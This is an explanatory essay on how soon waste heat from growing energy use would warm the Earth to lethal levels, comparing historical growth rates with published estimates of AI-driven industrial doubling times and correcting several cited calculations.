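Budyko and Murphy both calculate when waste heat would match absorbed sunlight. Murphy gets roughly 400 years and Budyko less than 200. They use the same physics, but Budyko assumes energy use grows about twice as fast.

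Three changes separate von Hoerner's answer from the modern one, and Mullan and Haqq-Misra give dates that show the effect of each. Raising the permitted warming from 1 degree to 12 moves von Hoerner's date only from about 2054 to 2090, because energy use doubles every decade at 7 percent growth. Starting from the energy people actually used in 2015, which was far less than he expected, moves the date to about 2120. Cutting growth from 7 to 2.6 percent then adds 170 years.

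### Growth has been slowing

Historical growth rates vary with the place and period measured. The steadiest record is for American energy use, which grew 2.9 percent a year from 1650 to 2009. World energy use grew an average of 2.6 percent a year from 1850 to 2015 by Mullan and Haqq-Misra's fit, 2.14 percent from 1964 to 2024, and 2.0 percent from 1975 to 2015. Balbi and Lingam put the average since 1800 at about 2 percent, although their own figures for 1800 and 2022 work out to 1.5 percent.

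These long averages probably don't all count the same fuels. At 2.6 percent growth a year, the world would have used only about a quarter of a terawatt in 1850, less than half of what Balbi and Lingam give for 1800. The most likely explanation is that some series leave out wood, which supplied much of the energy before coal. That makes their starting values too low and their growth rates too high.

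The latest figures are lower. The Energy Institute reports that world energy supply grew 1.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2025, which matches the IEA's average for the past decade. For 2025 alone, the IEA reports 1.3 percent and the Energy Institute 1.7 percent. Most of that gap arises because the Energy Institute corrects for the extra day in 2024, a leap year. Without the correction, its totals rise by 1.4 percent.

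A lower rate pushes the date back by centuries if it lasts:

| Growth per year | 12 degrees, with feedbacks | 12 degrees, simple formula | Boiling, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 455 years | 540 years | 720 years |
| 2% | 300 years | 350 years | 470 years |
| 2.3% | 260 years | 305 years | 410 years |
| 3% | 200 years | 235 years | 315 years |

A temporary slowdown barely delays reaching the threshold. Energy use grew 1.4 percent a year over the past decade. If it grew 2.3 percent a year from now on, it would reach the threshold only about four years later than if it had also grown 2.3 percent a year over that decade.

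The 1.3 or 1.4 percent rate may not last, because it averages countries with very different growth rates. In the Energy Institute's figures, energy supply in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, shrank by 0.2 percent a year over the decade, while supply in the rest of the world grew by 2.4 percent a year. The faster-growing group already uses 63 percent of the total, and its share is rising. If both groups kept their present rates, the world's growth rate would rise towards 2.4 percent, and energy use would reach the 12-degree threshold in about 310 years, compared with 500 years if the average stayed at 1.4 percent.

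But the faster group may well slow too. China accounted for 57 percent of the world's increase between 2015 and 2025, and growth elsewhere was only 0.8 percent a year. The IEA reports that growth in Chinese demand dropped sharply to 1.7 percent in 2025, partly because renewables displaced coal. American supply, however, rose 2.2 percent in 2025 after growing 0.2 percent a year over the decade, and the IEA names data centres among the causes.

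Some of the recent slowdown also comes from replacing coal with wind and solar power, which can happen only once. A coal plant loses more than half of its fuel's energy as heat, while statisticians count wind and solar power as fully efficient, so the switch lowers the measured energy supply without anyone using less electricity. At most, this could eliminate the two-thirds of world supply that now goes to waste. That would cut energy use to a third and offset 1.6 doublings, or about 50 years of growth at 2.3 percent a year. After that, energy use would again grow as fast as energy services.

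We cannot tell from the historical record whether growth is exponential. Mullan and Haqq-Misra also fit an S-shaped curve to the same data, with growth slowing after 2050 and energy use leveling off at 63 TW, about three times today's level. They acknowledge that they had no physical reason for choosing that ceiling, but the curve fits the data since 1850 adequately. At 63 TW, waste heat would warm the Earth by about 0.04 degrees and would never approach a lethal threshold.

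### What the authors conclude

None of these authors expects energy use to grow until the oceans boil. *Galactic-Scale Energy* admits at the outset that its assumptions are "deeply flawed", and Murphy wants the reader to notice. He argues by contradiction. If energy use kept growing at 2.3 percent a year, the Earth's surface would reach 100 °C in about four centuries, which no energy-using society could survive. The growth must therefore stop before then.

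Moving off the planet would only delay the end of this growth. Murphy calculates that at the same rate, people would need the Sun's entire output in 1,300 years and the output of every star in the galaxy 1,100 years after that. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so people could not reach most of those stars in time.

Murphy himself thinks energy use is more likely to peak and then decline, possibly within decades, than to keep growing. He points out that past growth depended on a rising population and a one-time store of fossil fuel, and that growth has been weakening for 50 years. He also argues that economic growth must end, which is more controversial.

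The proof is sound, but it gives only a latest possible date for the end of growth, not its cause. Growth could stop because people choose to stop, because energy becomes too expensive, or because the heat has started killing them. Lethal heat comes a century before boiling, so the proof alone does not guarantee that growth would stop before people started dying.

Others draw different conclusions from the same arithmetic. Von Hoerner used it to argue that people must find ways to stop growing on Earth, because emigration into space could never keep up. Mullan and Haqq-Misra suggest that it may help explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, since those that survive may be the ones that stopped growing. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) agrees that energy supply on Earth must peak within a few centuries if nothing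 else stops it sooner, but rejects the inference that growth itself must end. It treats the calculation as a sign of how quickly a civilisation can reach its planet's limits. It also warns that one country levelling off does not mean humanity as a whole has stopped growing for good.

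## Where do the proposed doubling times of months come from?

Doubling times of months are estimates of how fast robots and factories could build more robots and factories without human workers. With today's machines and methods, doubling would take about a year. Choosing methods that suit cheap robot labour would shorten this to between four and eight months. The shortest detailed estimate, ten days to a month, is a limit on how fast the energy supply alone could double, not a forecast for the economy.

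### Why the need for workers slows growth

A factory that makes machine tools can equip other factories, including more factories that make machine tools. This process is slow today because each new factory also needs workers, who can't be manufactured. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving notes that we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing far more would achieve little because there would be no workers for the extra factories.

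Robots that could do every job in the loop would remove this limit. Suppose that each dollar of plant and machinery produces a dollars of output a year, that people reinvest a share s of the output, and that a fraction d of the machinery wears out each year. The growth rate is then

r = s × a − d

With a fixed workforce, *a* falls as machines accumulate faster than people can operate them, and growth fades. If every new factory comes with its own robots, *a* stays the same as the economy grows, so growth is exponential. For example, if *a* is 1, *s* is one half and *d* is 0.1, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year and doubles every 1.7 years.

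In standard economic theory, growth in the richest countries depends on new ideas. Binder argues that the theory assumes workers can't be built. An economy that can build them can keep growing with the technology it already has.

### Two rough estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar named this process in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough. They expect three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces. Better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving into manual jobs could together produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Much later, machines built on the scale of molecules might copy themselves even faster.

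In one of two estimates of the doubling time for the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturers produced $2.60 of value in 2022 for every $5.40 of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce their own worth. If each new factory started work as soon as it was finished, compounding would reduce the doubling time to 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar think that robots working through the night and better management by AI could shorten it by a further factor of two to four, while construction delays and the cost of replacing human labour would lengthen it. They settle on a year or less.

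The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to do enough work to cover its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. That is too optimistic, because the price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot. If that cost is normally spread over ten years of production, it has to be recovered ten times as fast when the number of robots doubles every year. This correction raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight.

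The conclusion of *The Industrial Explosion* is less precise than "about a year" suggests, since the paper at one point sums up the initial doubling time as "a few years, rather than months or decades". Both methods also assume that all output is reinvested. In the discussion below the paper, one of its authors acknowledges that people reinvest only about 20 percent today, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued.

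### Growth that speeds up

The doubling time would stay constant if robot technology stood still, but halving the cost of making robots would let the same factories produce twice as many, doubling the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar therefore looked for an experience curve, which relates a product's cost to the total amount made so far. They found no reliable curve for robots, so they used curves from other fields. Costs halve after one to ten doublings of cumulative production in chemicals, two to ten in energy, and about three in the economy as a whole. They judge that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

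This rule shortens the total time a great deal. Suppose doublings take a year at first and the growth rate doubles after every three of them:

first three doublings = 3 × 12 months = 36 months

next three = 3 × 6 months = 18 months

next three = 3 × 3 months = 9 months

Nine doublings then take 5.25 years, compared with nine years at a constant rate. Without a limit, the rule would fit infinitely many doublings into six years, so it must break down at some point. Davidson and Hadshar used biology to set a limit on how short the doubling time could get. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, and complex self-copying machines would probably need some form of brain too.

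They also extended the experience curves from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built so far to 100 trillion, which would use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The resulting doubling time ranged from a few days to less than a second, which is too wide a range to be of almost any use for predicting the final speed. The rule is more useful for predicting the first few doublings, but even there it could fail if one type of machine improved more slowly than robots and held the others back.

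### The fastest economy that today's methods allow

Binder replaced these ratios with detailed data in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the aluminium that aircraft makers buy from smelters. Binder combined the 2017 tables, which cover 398 sectors, with figures for how much plant each sector owns and how quickly it wears out. He then calculated which mix of industries could grow fastest if all output were reinvested, a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann solved in the 1930s.

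In such an economy, every good has to cover three uses:

output = materials for other industries + replacement of worn-out plant + r × existing plant

Each of the 398 sectors has one such condition. Only one growth rate r lets all the sectors grow in step, and it is the fastest the economy can sustain.

For example, suppose an economy has a single industry. Each dollar of yearly output takes 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of repairs, and producing it requires 50 cents' worth of plant. The remaining 40 cents buy enough new plant to add 80 cents of yearly output, so r is 0.8 a year.

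Binder found almost the same rate, 0.79 a year, for the real tables, which means output would double in ten and a half months. Machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of output today to 17.1 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent.

The 0.79 figure assumes that plants run around the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency. It leaves out several things that would slow growth, which Binder adds one at a time. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it.

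| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, plants run as today | Doubling time, wartime hours | Doubling time, no pauses at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 10.5 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
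| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

The doubling time depends most on how much people consume. When Binder uses a standard economic model of saving, people reinvest a little over half of output, and the doubling time under wartime hours rises to 2.2 years. He thinks competition would push reinvestment higher, since after only two years a country that saved everything would have twice the output of one that saved half. But nobody knows how much people would choose to consume in an economy like this.

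The doubling time is not very sensitive to the cost of the robots. A humanoid robot working nearly all 8,760 hours in a year at $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work, so at a price of $30,000 it pays for itself in six weeks. Making both the robot bodies and the computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 to 18 months. However, plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase may not cover the worst case.

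### Several years to get up to speed

The American economy today makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow this fast. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly that mix could change, starting from when AI and robots can do every job. In this scenario, a planner shifts investment towards the industries most needed for growth, while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

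Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy, the sector that matters for waste heat, is the slowest of the important sectors because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay before new plant starts operating, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With 30 percent reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

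The size of the investment has relatively little effect on how soon the economy doubles. In a simpler model by Binder, investors put money into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The economy doubles in about five years if they invest 13 percent of national output each year, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1 percent. The smaller investment adds only about seven years because the automated sector makes up the difference by doubling.

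This timetable describes an economy that a planner runs with growth as the goal. Real investors might hesitate, and early robot factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. But if automation spreads gradually, part of the shift will already have happened by the time it is complete.

### How months become possible without new inventions

Companies chose today's production methods for a world of expensive workers and low interest rates. If robots worked for a small fraction of human wages and capital doubled every year, other methods would make more sense. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that switching to such methods would bring growth to 100 to 200 percent a year, compounded continuously, or a doubling every four to eight months.

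Some of the gain comes from dropping what only humans need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, and Binder trusts this part most. Cheaper and less durable machines also help. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor choice in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would grow a billionfold before the machine wore out, and the machine would be a negligible part of the total for nearly all of its working life.

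Old methods also become attractive again when labour is cheap. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. Binder calculates that the growth rate American production methods would permit with free labour has more than halved since 1947. He had a computer choose the cheapest method from five different years for each of 97 types of goods. The result is least certain for goods that have changed a lot, because the data compare them by inflation-adjusted value instead of tons or kilowatt-hours.

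At these speeds, delays become much more important. If capital would grow at a rate a without delays, and new plant takes a time τ to start working, the actual rate r satisfies

r = a × e^(−rτ)

A six-month delay lowers a growth rate of 0.8 a year to 0.59, which lengthens the doubling time from 10 to 14 months. It also lowers a rate of 2 a year to 1.13, which lengthens the doubling time from 4 to 7 months. Once the delay is comparable to the doubling time, better machines speed up growth only a little unless people also build faster.

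### How fast could an energy supply reproduce itself?

In the fourth part of the series, Binder finds that energy is the tightest constraint on growth. With fossil fuels and the changes for human-free production, the whole economy could grow at up to 1.15 a year, doubling every seven months. If electricity from today's solar panels replaced the fossil fuels, the limit would drop to 0.48 a year, a doubling every 17 months. Fossil fuels, however, would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out.

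Solar panels slow growth because making them takes so much energy. The energy payback time is how long an energy system needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If T is this time, a system that puts all its output into building copies of itself cannot grow faster than

r = 1/T

For present-day solar panels, T is about a year. Much of the energy used to manufacture them goes into making them last for decades outdoors. Binder designed a system meant to last only one year. Its panels would be made of thin plastic film, which machines would roll out over the ground and staple down. Under the film are two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and back would provide power at night.

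In one version of the design, the power travels 1,000 kilometres to where people use it. Building the system takes 0.90 megajoules (MJ, a million joules) for each watt it delivers on average. About 0.15 of this goes into the panels, 0.57 into cables, converters and power lines, and 0.17 into storage. The payback calculation is then:

energy to build one watt of supply = 0.90 MJ

energy that one watt delivers in a day = 86,400 joules = 0.0864 MJ

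payback time = 0.90/0.0864 = 10.4 days

shortest doubling time = 0.693 × 10.4 = 7.2 days

This leaves out the energy used to build the factories. A factory normally spreads that energy over decades of production, but in an economy that doubles every two weeks most factories are only a few weeks old. The faster the growth, the more factory energy each panel has to repay. By Binder's estimate, the payback time becomes 10.4 + 154r days, where r is the growth rate per day. Setting r times this payback time equal to 1 gives

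154r² + 10.4r = 1

r = 0.054 per day

shortest doubling time = 0.693/0.054 = 13 days

The time needed to make materials and set up plants raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across four designs, with and without storage and long power lines, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if each shipment between production stages takes up to twelve days.

This range is a limit on how fast the energy supply can grow, and the rest of the economy could be far slower. Robots and computer chips need long and complicated supply chains, which Binder admits are harder to analyse from basic physics. By his figures for today's methods, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and the economy would still take five and a half months to double. For it to double in weeks, everything else would also have to become much faster to build.

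Nobody has built this energy system either. Factories do not yet make the double-layer perovskite cells at scale. Researchers have shown that a key catalyst in the batteries lasts hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. The general argument is more secure than the details, because the energy payback time could be several times longer and still allow a doubling within months.

### Machines that copy themselves in minutes

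Much shorter times appear in work on nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimated that the smallest machine able to copy itself might contain 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to make a copy. A more general system that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler described would need about 1,000 seconds.

Freitas was studying a possible disaster in which such machines eat all living things. Starting from one machine, they could in principle use up the carbon in the biosphere in about two hours. He found that they would have to work far more slowly to avoid being noticed by their heat. If they released roughly 100 MJ for every kilogram processed, keeping the warming to about 4 degrees would take 20 months instead of two hours. These machines also depend on living matter for fuel, so we can't infer from their copying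 speed how fast an economy that mines and smelts rock could grow.

In a fictional story published in 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could end humanity, imagine generators that copy themselves every hour. The story gives no engineering basis for that rate.

### Measured and assumed inputs

The detailed estimates mix good industrial statistics with guesses about machines that do not exist.

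| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What industries buy from each other | 398 US sectors in 2017 | Measured |
| Plant owned by each sector, and its wear | US national accounts | Measured, partly from the age at which firms retire equipment |
| Energy needed to make common materials | Engineering databases | Measured |
| Share of jobs that AI and robots can do | All of them | Assumed |
| Price of a humanoid robot body | $30,000 | Assumed; today's cost is in the low hundreds of thousands |
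| Computing needed to replace a worker | Based on one estimate for the human brain | Assumed, with a very wide range |
| Average delay before new plant works | 1 month for equipment, 6 months for buildings | Assumed, with fast recent projects as a guide |
| Share of output reinvested | All, or a little over half | Assumed |
| Lightweight solar system | One year of service | Designed on paper |

The statistics support the claim that existing machinery could reproduce itself in about a year if labour were free. Binder got similar results from other rich countries' data, so the estimate is not peculiar to American industry. The tables do not show whether labour will ever be close to free.

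### Why many economists expect much slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would raise American output by about 1 percent in total over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities. It may be a reasonable forecast for AI that helps with some tasks, but it doesn't cover AI that could do all of them.

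Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, offer a stronger reason for doubt. They model production as tasks that depend on one another, so the slowest-improving tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output. In key sectors of the US economy, they find that productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster on tasks done by machines than on tasks done by people. Yet in their model, productivity growth falls sharply if no further tasks are automated, even though the machines keep improving. A few tasks that only people can do could therefore slow growth in an otherwise automated economy.

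Binder replies that people freed from other tasks could do the ones that remain. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the rest. But twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings. By the simple formula, energy use would have to grow about a thousandfold from today's level to cause lethal heat. For an increase that large, humans could be needed for no more than one task in a thousand. Binder's reply therefore works for the early doublings, but the later ones depend on almost complete automation.

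The two sides also measure different things. Economists usually forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, while Binder counts physical output such as steel and electricity. If machines made goods extremely cheap while people kept paying each other for childcare and concerts, GDP could grow slowly even as factories multiplied and gave off more waste heat. Slow GDP growth would therefore not rule out fast growth in energy use, unless the weak links were in industry itself.

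Chips could be one of those weak links. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* names chip production as probably the slowest of the feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. Chip factories are complex and take a long time to build and start up. Binder answers that computing is only a small share of the capital in his fastest-growing economy, so investors could make up for long delays by starting more chip factories early. But he has not studied the bottleneck in detail, and an industry's small share of total capital doesn't prove that money alone can expand it quickly.

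Construction delays slow growth, but Binder calculates that they still allow doubling times of months. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Because materials arrive throughout construction, the average delay is only about half the building time. Even an average delay of two years for buildings, equivalent to about four years of construction, lowers the growth rate in his calculation only from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, or a doubling every 17 months.

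Worse ores would barely slow growth at first. Binder expects that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc will need two to three times as much capital per ton over the next several doublings. That increase and a smaller one for iron would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is a bigger problem because quadrupling the economy would largely exhaust the world's reserves. Growth beyond that would need other fuels or electricity and would happen at the slower rates given above.

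Binder's estimates for ores stop at an economy ten times today's size, which is only 3.3 doublings away. By then, miners would have to use ore containing about 0.15 percent copper, down from about 0.5 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take hundreds of times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and he expects further substitutes for other scarce materials. This is plausible, since industry has often found substitutes before, but no one has checked it material by material for an economy a thousand times larger.

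Even if all these replies are right, they show only that very fast growth is physically possible. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made this point and added that Binder's work provides very little evidence about how likely such growth is. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive economic growth, updated monthly, and reports no decisive evidence that a takeoff has begun.

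## How soon would lethal heat arrive with AI-driven doubling times?

If world energy use doubled every year, the Earth would be 12 degrees warmer after about 11 years. If it doubled every three months, that warming would take a little over three years. Both figures allow for the time the oceans need to warm up and count from the day energy use starts to double that fast, which has not happened yet. Two published calculations for an AI-driven economy give 26 and 67 years to a hotter limit, the boiling point of water. Another paper puts a threshold only 6.5 years away, but that figure is for greenhouse warming, to which heat from machines contributes almost nothing.

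### Years until energy use is high enough

The simple formula gives 10.0 doublings of energy use from today's 20.8 TW to reach the 12-degree threshold, or 8.5 if feedbacks from water vapour and ice are included. Boiling takes 13.4 doublings. The time left is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | 12 degrees, with feedbacks | 12 degrees, simple formula | Boiling, simple formula |
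|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 17 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 1 year | 2 times | 8.5 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 6 months | 4 times | 4.3 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 3 months | 16 times | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 8.5 months | 10 months | 13 months |

These are the times at which energy use becomes high enough to cause the warming. The temperature itself gets there later.

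The top rows are the best supported, since Forethought and *The AI Industrial Explosion* both estimate a doubling time of about a year with today's technology. A doubling time of three months is shorter than Binder's estimates for a whole economy, and one month is near the limit for the energy supply alone.

The exact threshold matters much less at these speeds than at historical growth rates. If energy use doubles every three months, it reaches the boiling threshold only ten months after the threshold for 12 degrees of warming.

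In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), the independent researcher Carl Shulman lists heat among the limits on a world economy that doubles in well under a year. He suggests an energy budget equal to 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, enough for about a million watts per person. That is 400 times today's 2,500 watts, or 8.6 doublings, so energy use that doubled every year would reach the budget in less than nine years. If all of this energy were new heat, it would warm the Earth slightly past the 12-degree threshold once feedbacks are included. His budget is therefore too high unless much of the energy comes from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

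### A slower start

The table assumes that growth runs at full speed from the first day, but an economy would need years to build up the right industries. In Binder's case with half of output reinvested, the first doubling of energy production takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. If every later doubling also took 2.3 years, ten doublings would take 25 years. If people reinvested everything after the second doubling, and each later doubling took 14 months, ten would take about 16 years.

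If AI's energy use alone doubled every year, starting from the roughly 66 gigawatts that data centres use now, warming would reach the 12-degree threshold after about 18 years instead of 10.

The table also assumes that energy use grows as fast as output. If energy use grew at 90 percent of that rate, each wait would be 11 percent longer. An economy that mainly builds machines, power plants and metalworks is unlikely to need much less energy per unit of output than today's economy, much of which is services.

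### If each doubling is faster than the last

The times above assume a constant doubling time. In the earlier example of growth that speeds up, it starts at one year and halves after every third doubling. Energy use then grows as follows:

after 3 doublings: 3 years, 8 times today's energy use

after 6 doublings: 4.5 years, 64 times

after 9 doublings: 5.25 years, 512 times

after 12 doublings: 5.63 years, 4,096 times

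Energy use reaches the 12-degree threshold after 5.4 years and the boiling threshold after 5.7. The boiling threshold takes ten times as much energy but comes only four months later, because by then energy use doubles every three to seven weeks.

Doublings that fast may be impossible, but ruling them out changes the result little. If the doubling time could never drop below three months, energy use would reach the 12-degree threshold after 5.5 years instead of 5.4. With a minimum of six months, it would take 6.5 years. The first few doublings take most of the time, and during them energy use is still far too low to warm the planet noticeably.

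How quickly growth speeds up makes a bigger difference. At the slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, where the doubling time halves after every five doublings, reaching the 12-degree threshold would take 7.5 years. At the fast end, where the doubling time halves after every doubling, it would take two years. But the last few doublings would then each take less than a week, and no one has shown that a factory could copy itself nearly that fast.

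### Naudé's 26 years

The economist Wim Naudé estimates that the oceans would boil about 26 years after the invention of an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, argues that the Industrial Revolution began the final phase of human history, and he compares economic growth to a tumour that eventually kills its host. The waste heat calculation is a small part of the paper. It follows Murphy's method, starting from 18 TW:

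waste heat needed for boiling = 220,165 TW

ln(220,165/18) = 9.41

time left = 9.41/0.35 = 26.9 years

The 0.35 comes from Naudé's assumption that superintelligence raises economic growth to 35 percent a year. He multiplies that rate by 0.9, the correlation he assumes between economic growth and growth in energy use. The product is 0.315, but he writes it as 0.35. Dividing by the correct product gives 29.9 years, which matches the roughly 30 years he gives elsewhere in the paper.

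The 35 percent growth rate could also be compounded annually, which is how economists usually report growth. The continuous rate is then 0.30, and multiplying that by 0.9 raises the answer to 35 years.

Naudé's calculation should use the elasticity, the percentage by which energy use grows when the economy grows by 1 percent, rather than a correlation. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, and it can be 0.9 whether energy use grows half as fast as the economy or twice as fast. If the elasticity were 0.5, boiling would take 54 years.

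At Naudé's corrected growth rate of 0.315, energy use doubles every 2.2 years. Binder estimates the same doubling time for an economy that consumes nearly half its output, but the match is a coincidence, since Naudé assumes his growth rate and Binder derives one from industrial data. At Naudé's rate, energy use would reach the 12-degree threshold after 22 years, or 19 with feedbacks. He acknowledges that the Earth would probably become too hot for people long before the oceans boiled.

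Naudé also considers whether more efficient computers could prevent this. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a physical limit known as Landauer's principle. Efficiency therefore cannot improve forever, and he concludes that if the number of operations doubles every two years, energy use must eventually grow with it.

Energy use could take a long time to follow computation, however. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, report that today's best logic circuits typically release about 100,000 times the minimum heat set by Landauer's principle. In principle, closing that gap would allow 16.6 doublings of computation without any increase in energy use. At one doubling every two years, that would take 33 years, longer than Naudé's countdown. Real computers must run fast and will probably never get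 close to the minimum, but Landauer's principle alone is not enough to conclude that computing would overheat the Earth in 30 years. Growth in steel, machinery and power plants is a stronger reason to expect energy use to rise.

### Sixty-seven years at 15 percent

Nachtrieb and Smith use a slower growth rate of 15 percent a year, at which energy use would double every 4.6 years. They divide their figure for boiling, 10.0, by this rate to get 67 years.

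Starting from the actual surface temperature of 288 kelvin reduces 10.0 to 9.3 and shortens the time to 62 years. The 12-degree threshold comes after 46 years, or 39 with feedbacks.

These figures apply AI's growth rate to all the world's energy use. If only AI's own use grew that fast, boiling would come after about 100 years and the 12-degree threshold after 85.

A blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), treats 67 years as an upper bound, because the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100 °C. This is right if all energy use grows 15 percent a year. The post also objects that Nachtrieb and Smith count only the electricity for running data centres and leave out the energy needed to build new ones every year. This objection is mistaken, because the calculation starts from 633 exajoules, the whole world's energy use, which includes construction.

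Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. By their own figures, this would happen slightly later, around 2056, with AI starting at 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and growing 15 percent a year while other uses grow 2 percent.

| Calculation | What grows, and how fast | Published time to boiling | Corrected time to boiling | 12 degrees, simple formula | 12 degrees, with feedbacks |
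|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudé | All energy use, 31.5% a year | 26 years | 30 years | 22 years | 19 years |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | All energy use, 15% a year | 67 years | 62 years | 46 years | 39 years |
| Nachtrieb and Smith's rate, for AI only | AI's energy use, 15% a year | None | 100 years | 85 years | 78 years |

The growth rates in the table are continuous, and they explain why these times are so much longer than the ones for doubling every year or faster. Nachtrieb and Smith's 15 percent is for an industry that still depends on human builders, while the doubling times of a year or less are for an economy that no longer does.

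### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu warn that heat from human activity will cross a critical threshold within 6.5 years, and that AI could shorten this to four or five. Their figure describes the Earth's energy imbalance rather than waste heat, so it does not imply that the estimates above are far too long.

The imbalance is the rate at which the planet is gaining heat. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), which repeats the 6.5-year figure, defines it as incoming sunlight minus outgoing infrared radiation. About 90 percent of the gain goes into the oceans, and the rest warms the air and land and melts ice. The imbalance exists mainly because greenhouse gases have reduced the heat that escapes to space.

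Zhu and Zhu estimate how much more heat the Earth can take up before average warming reaches 1.5 degrees. They put the remaining margin at 0.3 degrees and multiply it by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree:

heat still allowed = 0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³ = 1.42 × 10²³ joules

present imbalance = 1.36 W/m² = 2.19 × 10²² joules a year

time left = 6.5 years

The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the accumulating heat, which Zhu and Zhu call "un-emitted waste heat", is sunlight. The world's energy use releases 655 exajoules (6.55 × 10²⁰ joules) a year, or 3 percent of the imbalance. At that rate, waste heat would take 217 years to fill the remaining margin, even if none of it escaped to space. Because it does escape, today's rate of waste heat could continue forever without warming the Earth by more than a few hundredths of a degree.

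The energy imbalance measures how fast the Earth is gaining heat, but not how much of that heat comes from each source, just as the rate at which a bath fills doesn't show how much water comes from each tap. It also doesn't measure how hot the Earth already is. If people released a steady 43 W/m² of waste heat, the Earth would warm by 12 degrees and then stop gaining heat, so the imbalance would be zero even though the planet stayed lethally hot.

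In their first paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that the Earth can get rid of only so much waste heat, but they never put a number on the limit. In the second paper, they use the Earth's energy imbalance, a number from climate science that doesn't measure such a limit. They acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and that heat from AI is still a minor factor. However, their equation for the imbalance leaves out the greenhouse effect. It adds "baseline human waste heat" to the heat from AI and subtracts the heat that AI saves by making society more efficient. The equation therefore implies that reducing waste heat could eliminate the imbalance, although eliminating all waste heat would remove only 3 percent of it.

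The heat AI gives off is also very unlikely to shorten the countdown to four or five years. AI would have to release, on average, 10 to 20 times as much heat as the whole world's energy use does now. Data centres account for about 0.3 percent of that energy use, and their demand now doubles about every five years. It would have to start doubling every three or four months immediately.

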